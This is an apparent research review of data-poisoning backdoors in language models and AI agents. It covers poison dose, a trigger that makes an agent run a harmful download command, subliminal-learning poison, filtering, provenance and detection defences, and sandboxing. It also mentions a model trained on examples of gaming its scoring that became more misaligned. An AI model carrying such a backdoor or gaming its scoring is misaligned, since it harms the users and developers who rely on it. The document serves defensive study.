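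With 250 documents, the attack failed, scoring 0.0% in both runs in the table and in three more with the natural trigger, one for each model size. This result is not directly comparable with the 2025 experiments, because the documents held only about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the text used there. The team also did not test the 4B model with the natural trigger at any dose between 250 documents and the full 0.1%, where evidence would matter most.

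Zhang and colleagues also trained on 100 billion tokens, so their gibberish backdoor can be compared with the 4B agent's command backdoor. The gibberish backdoor survived post-training when 0.001% of the tokens, about a million, were poisoned. The command backdoor succeeded on 0.8% of prompts with ten times as much poison (0.01%). The measures and post-training recipes differ, but a gap this large suggests that harmful actions need more poison than gibberish does, at least when the attacker can reach only the pretraining data.

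The behaviour itself may take few poisoned examples to teach. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, a few dozen were enough to make a Llama model comply with harmful requests, but those examples had the same format as the test and no further training followed them. A backdoor planted in pretraining has to carry over to a format the attacker has never seen and then last through post-training, and these two requirements probably account for most of the extra poison needed.

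A higher required count of poisoned documents would still be consistent with the near-constant claim, as long as it stayed about the same across model sizes. Hu and colleagues' main runs can't test this because they all used the same amount of data. The smaller runs come closer, since each model had its own Chinchilla-optimal corpus. If the count decided success, 50,000 poisoned documents should have worked about equally well in all three models, but the results were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. The poison rate doesn't explain these results either, since the 0.6B model had the highest rate and was the least vulnerable.

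These numbers come from one run per setting, so they can't settle the question. The 1.7B model's 20.8% is higher than the result of any of the three main runs at that size, though each of those had about ten times as many poisoned documents. Nobody has yet shown whether the poison count for an agent backdoor stays nearly constant.

Whether the attacker needs a constant count or a constant rate matters more here than it did for gibberish. Suppose an attack takes 500,000 documents in a smaller training run, and the developer trains on 10 trillion tokens. If the count is constant, the attacker still needs 500,000 documents. If the rate has to stay at 0.1%, the attacker needs 50 million. At the 4% inclusion rate for comments on pages that accept them, the attacker would have to post about 12.5 million comments in the first case and 1.25 billion in the second. Even 12.5 million is about 2,000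 times as many as 250 documents would require.

### Extrapolating to frontier models

Hu and colleagues found that success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. That is a long extrapolation from 4 billion parameters, and the wide ranges for the smaller models make the slope uncertain. Zhan and colleagues found no steady increase with size between 3 and 30 billion parameters, although they planted their backdoors differently.

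Frontier developers may also do far more post-training, so reinforcement learning on 200 tasks is a weak test of what a large commercial programme would do to a backdoor. Hu and colleagues did not include midtraining, a stage many developers now add between pretraining and post-training to give more weight to high-quality data. If that data is clean, the slow decay in Pythia suggests that midtraining would weaken a backdoor somewhat, but an attacker who gets poison into the favoured sources could benefit from the extra weight.

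Some open-model developers have planted harmless backdoors in full-scale training runs so that others can study them. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) reports doing this in models with up to 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. Bouger and colleagues describe studies that trace how a language-switching trigger works inside these models, so a simple backdoor can evidently take hold at that volume of data. *Apertus* (2025) describes a similar backdoor, planted only in pretraining to test whether it would last through realistic post-training. The training data included 50 backdoor conversations twice each, for 100 exposures. Since 100 documents were too few in the 2025 pretraining experiments, if the backdoor were missing from the finished model, post-training may not have been what removed it.

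All these backdoors involve either a simple change of output or a fixed command that the model can memorize. An attacker might prefer a coding agent that adds subtle flaws suited to each program it edits. Hu and colleagues consider it an open question whether poisoned pretraining data can plant a backdoor that flexible and make it last.

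## What filtering, provenance checks and backdoor detection can do

Developers can't count on later training to remove a backdoor, so they also need ways to keep poison out of the data and to find backdoors in the trained model. Souly and colleagues suggest data filtering and backdoor detection, and call for defences that work on very large datasets even when the number of poisoned samples stays constant.

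Chapman and colleagues are fairly optimistic about these defenses because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first. The developer can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model, using whatever methods exist by that time. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason.

The argument is strongest for stored text, because an attacker can't revise a document that is already in an archive, and developers can still search for it with a filter invented next year. But the attacker knows the trigger and the developer doesn't. A developer who finds a backdoor after training may have to pay to retrain the model, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public.

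If the attacker knows the developer's filter in advance, the developer may in effect be moving first. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, the research organisation Forethought raises the possibility that an attacker could keep revising poison against a filter until it gets through. It suggests that AI companies restrict who knows how their filters work. Open datasets such as Dolma 3 have public filters, so anyone can test poison against them.

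### Filtering out a few hundred documents

The 13B model in the 2025 experiments trained on 260 billion tokens. If the clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, that is about 155 million documents, of which 250 were poisoned. Suppose the developer has a filter with 99% recall, meaning that it catches 99% of poisoned documents. On average, two or three of the 250 get through. To have 250 survive, the attacker needs

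documents reaching the filter = poison count ÷ (1 − recall) = 250 ÷ 0.01 = 25,000

The next table repeats this for other levels of recall. The last column applies the 4% inclusion rate for comments on pages that accept them, with the poison filter added after the ordinary quality filters.

| Recall | Survivors out of 250 | Documents needed for 250 to survive | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|---|
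| 60% | 100 | 625 | about 16,000 |
| 90% | 25 | 2,500 | about 63,000 |
| 99% | 2–3 | 25,000 | about 630,000 |
| 99.9% | 0–1 | 250,000 | about 6.3 million |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this filter would also discard about 155,000 clean documents. That is a thousandth of the data, so the developer could delete every flagged document with little loss. But only about one in 630 flagged documents would be poisoned, so the developer would struggle to tell from them whether anyone was attacking.

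With a near-constant poison count, the ratio of false alarms to poisoned documents rises as the dataset grows. A dataset of 10 trillion tokens holds about 6 billion documents of the same length, so the same filter would raise 6 million false alarms while catching the same 248 poisoned documents. If attackers had to poison a fixed percentage of the dataset, the number of poisoned documents would grow with it and the ratio would stay the same. The poison is therefore harder to find in larger datasets, although deleting the flagged documents would still remove about the same share of the data.

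Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall, partly because so little poison is enough. That seems too pessimistic when the attacker has only just enough documents. A filter with 60% recall could have defeated an attacker who planted 250 documents, because it would have left 100, too few to plant the gibberish backdoor reliably. In Hu and colleagues' own runs, cutting the poison tenfold, as a filter with 90% recall would, almost eliminated the 4B agent's response to the inserted trigger. Near-perfect recall becomes necessary when the attacker can plant far more documents than the backdoor requires. If the attacker planted 25,000, a developer would need 99.6% recall to get down to 100.

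Their other, more worrying reason is that filters searching for known patterns or anomalies have little to detect. The more effective of their two document styles looks like ordinary prose, and a natural trigger adds no rare string. Even 90% recall may be hard to reach against such text. Slanted claims also survived Graf and colleagues' paraphrasing test far more often than gibberish did, which supports this concern.

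The arithmetic also assumes that the filter catches each document independently. One attacker's documents probably resemble each other, so a filter might catch nearly all of them or nearly none. An average recall of 99% over many attacks could mean that the filter misses every document in one attack out of a hundred, and an attacker who can test attacks beforehand will look for that one. The resemblance can also help the developer, who can search for similar documents after finding a few.

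### Data that looks harmless on its own

A developer might test a contractor's dataset by training a model on it and checking for odd behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that such a test can miss a backdoor that appears only after the developer adds clean data.

Their main experiment used subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though nothing in that output visibly relates to it. They instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The team then mixed in 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72% of the time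 when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the control prompts.

Longer training doesn't explain this, because training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. A shortage of poisoned lists doesn't explain it either, because twenty times as many without clean ones gave a German rate of at most 4%. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and was zero when all of them were.

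Clarke and colleagues think the clean lists settle an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the model can attribute the German to the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the name or the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They express this in a simple regression model, where L is the fraction of the trait that appears when a conversation includes the trigger:

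L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the team's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and about 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. The formula also implies that clean data can't make up for too little poison, and in the experiments Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists.

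Subliminal learning requires the two models to share a base model, which would limit an attacker, but the effect also appeared without a shared base model. In one test, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming its scoring under a prompt that asked for this. After training on those examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When four fifths of the training examples were clean, it gave misaligned answers to 15.7%.

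Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models and a simple image classifier, but did not test pretraining. The clean data usually had to resemble the poison closely. When they replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German disappeared. The result therefore matters most for fine-tuning datasets that a developer checks one at a time and then combines. Testing the final mixture would be safer, though the developer would still have to include the trigger in the test. They also suggest removing features that identify a source, such as its templates or tags, before mixing datasets. They have not tested this as a defence, but removing the names from all the prompts eliminated the German backdoor in all nine settings they tried.

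Some fine-tuning poison also resists filters and audits. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a research post, describes poisoning that made models fonder of Catholicism whenever a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. Defences had little effect, even when given the greatest possible advantages. The researchers also report that success depended on the percentage of poison, because 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. That comparison is weak evidence against a constant count, since 2,000 examples may already have been more than enough.

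### What provenance checks can vouch for

Provenance is a checkable record of where a piece of data came from and whether it has changed. Carlini and colleagues proposed a check to detect files altered by attackers who buy expired domains. The publisher of a list of web addresses computes a cryptographic hash of the file at each address, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone who later downloads the file recomputes its hash and discards the file if the hashes differ.

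Six of the ten datasets the researchers studied now come with hashes, and the team added an option to check hashes to the most popular download tool. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but most of the tools people used to download them didn't check the hashes. Three newer datasets, released after the researchers first published their warning, had no hashes.

People may be reluctant to use strict hash checks partly because they discard good data. Of the 3.3 million images in the original CC-3M dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 62% of the surviving images, even though websites often resize or re-encode images for innocent reasons. A looser fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design an image to fool it.

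For Wikipedia, the team proposed changing the timing of snapshots so that an attacker can't make an edit just before one. Volunteers take about 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place much longer, and the researchers estimate that this would protect about 89.5% of articles. Wikipedia could also hold back each snapshot while trusted moderators' corrections are applied. Extending the window for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither change would stop an attacker who uses many accounts to restore the edits or who makes changes too subtle for moderators to notice.

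Hashes and delayed snapshots protect content that was good when someone first recorded it. If an attacker publishes a malicious page before the crawler arrives, the recorded hash will match the malicious page. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted original version and no curator who can spot bad edits. They suggest trusting content only if it appears on many websites, which would force an attacker to poison many sites. For text, this would also discard much of the web's useful content, because a good article often appears in only one place.

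Official guidance has the same gap. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and five other agencies from the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand recommend hashes, digital signatures and a tamper-evident log of every change to the data. They acknowledge that web-crawled datasets have no original to hash, and advise organisations that can't check such data properly to avoid it until some trust infrastructure exists. For companies that build large models, they call filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and don't prescribe a method.

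The agencies also want developers to provide evidence that their filters work, such as test results. This is in some tension with Forethought's suggestion of secrecy, although a company could publish a filter's recall without publishing the filter.

One piece of the agencies' advice now looks doubtful. They suggest that, if there are few poisoned samples, developers add clean data to "outnumber" them so that the model forgets them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues showed that extra clean data made little difference to the effect of a few hundred poisoned documents, and in Clarke and colleagues' experiments it made the backdoor stronger.

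### Looking for a backdoor in the trained model

If poison gets past the filter, the developer can still look for its effects. Some methods examine the model's inputs for likely triggers or alter each input slightly to try to break a trigger. Others try to reconstruct the trigger from the model, or compare the model's internals with those of clean models. Developers can also retrain a suspect model or prune suspicious parts of it, though Souly and colleagues note that retraining on harmless examples can be ineffective for large models.

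Input inspection tends to raise false alarms because ordinary text is full of unusual strings. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a detector for models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right wrongly flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of harmless prompts on clean models. The target was 5%. At those rates, a service handling a million harmless prompts a day would flag 52,000 to 76,000 of them. Natural triggers are even harder to filter, because blocking them would also block the victim's normal requests.

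Reconstructing the trigger avoids some of this trouble. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, studied backdoors that attackers plant in a pretrained model before uploading it for others to fine-tune. They found that the trigger gives very different texts almost the same internal representation. In a backdoored version of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, the average similarity between triggered texts was 0.99, compared with 0.65 in the clean version, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. Their program searches for words that produce this pattern, and it detected at least 98.3% of backdoors in tests across 15 pretrained models.

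A developer who knows the trigger can retrain the model specifically against it. *Patronus* recovers triggers, retrains the model against them, and also checks incoming text for them. But the attackers in *Patronus* controlled all of pretraining and deliberately made the model represent triggered texts similarly. A backdoor that a model learns from a few hundred web pages might not produce such a clear pattern.

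Other detectors examine the model's weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a test based on how fine-tuning had changed the weights flagged every backdoored model in a run with 50 suspects. It also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researchers adjusted for the overall size of each model's changes, the test flagged none of the six. But six models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 39%, testing six clean models would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time.

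*EntropyScan* (2026) reports a larger test, on models that process both pictures and text. Its detector caught 97.3% of 96 backdoored models and flagged none of 96 clean ones. Scanners can do much worse without a clean model for comparison. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested a scanner on three backdoored and five clean models, with no reference model for the clean ones. The scanner found anomalies in clean models too, so it labelled them "suspicious".

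A developer who suspects that a fine-tuned model has a backdoor can compare it with the version from before fine-tuning. If the poison was in the pretraining data, there is no earlier clean version, and training one would require knowing which documents to leave out. High detection rates on fine-tuned models are therefore encouraging for people who download models or adapters from strangers, but they are much weaker evidence that a laboratory could find a backdoor planted through its own web crawl.

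### Limiting what an agent can do

Because developers can't guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to monitor what a deployed agent does. Whatever the trigger looks like, the agent has to issue a harmful command before it can do damage, and the system around it can intervene at that point. They suggest several controls:

- running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what its commands can reach
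- giving it only the permissions that its task requires
- restricting risky operations to an approved list, or asking a person to confirm them
- having a classifier screen each command before it runs.

The command in their experiments had to download a script from the internet, so a sandbox without internet access would have stopped it even if every other defence had failed. But many useful agents need internet access, so their developers have to rely more on screening and confirmation.

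Screening has to be very reliable if the agent meets the trigger often. With the natural trigger, Hu and colleagues' 4B agent issued the command on 50.9% of single tries. Suppose a classifier independently blocks 99% of those commands. About 0.5% of tries would still succeed, and over 32 tries the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.509 × 0.01)^32 ≈ 15%

The classifier would probably treat a fixed command the same way each time, so it might block every attempt or none. A blocked command also gives the developer a warning that filters rarely provide, because it shows what the backdoor does and which input triggered it. The developer can then block the command everywhere and search the training data for its source.

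These controls work best when the harmful act is a recognisable command. They would do little against a coding agent that adds a subtle security flaw to a program, because the agent is only editing files, as its user asked. The damage comes later, when someone runs the program outside the sandbox, so the user would have to catch the flaw by reviewing and testing the code.
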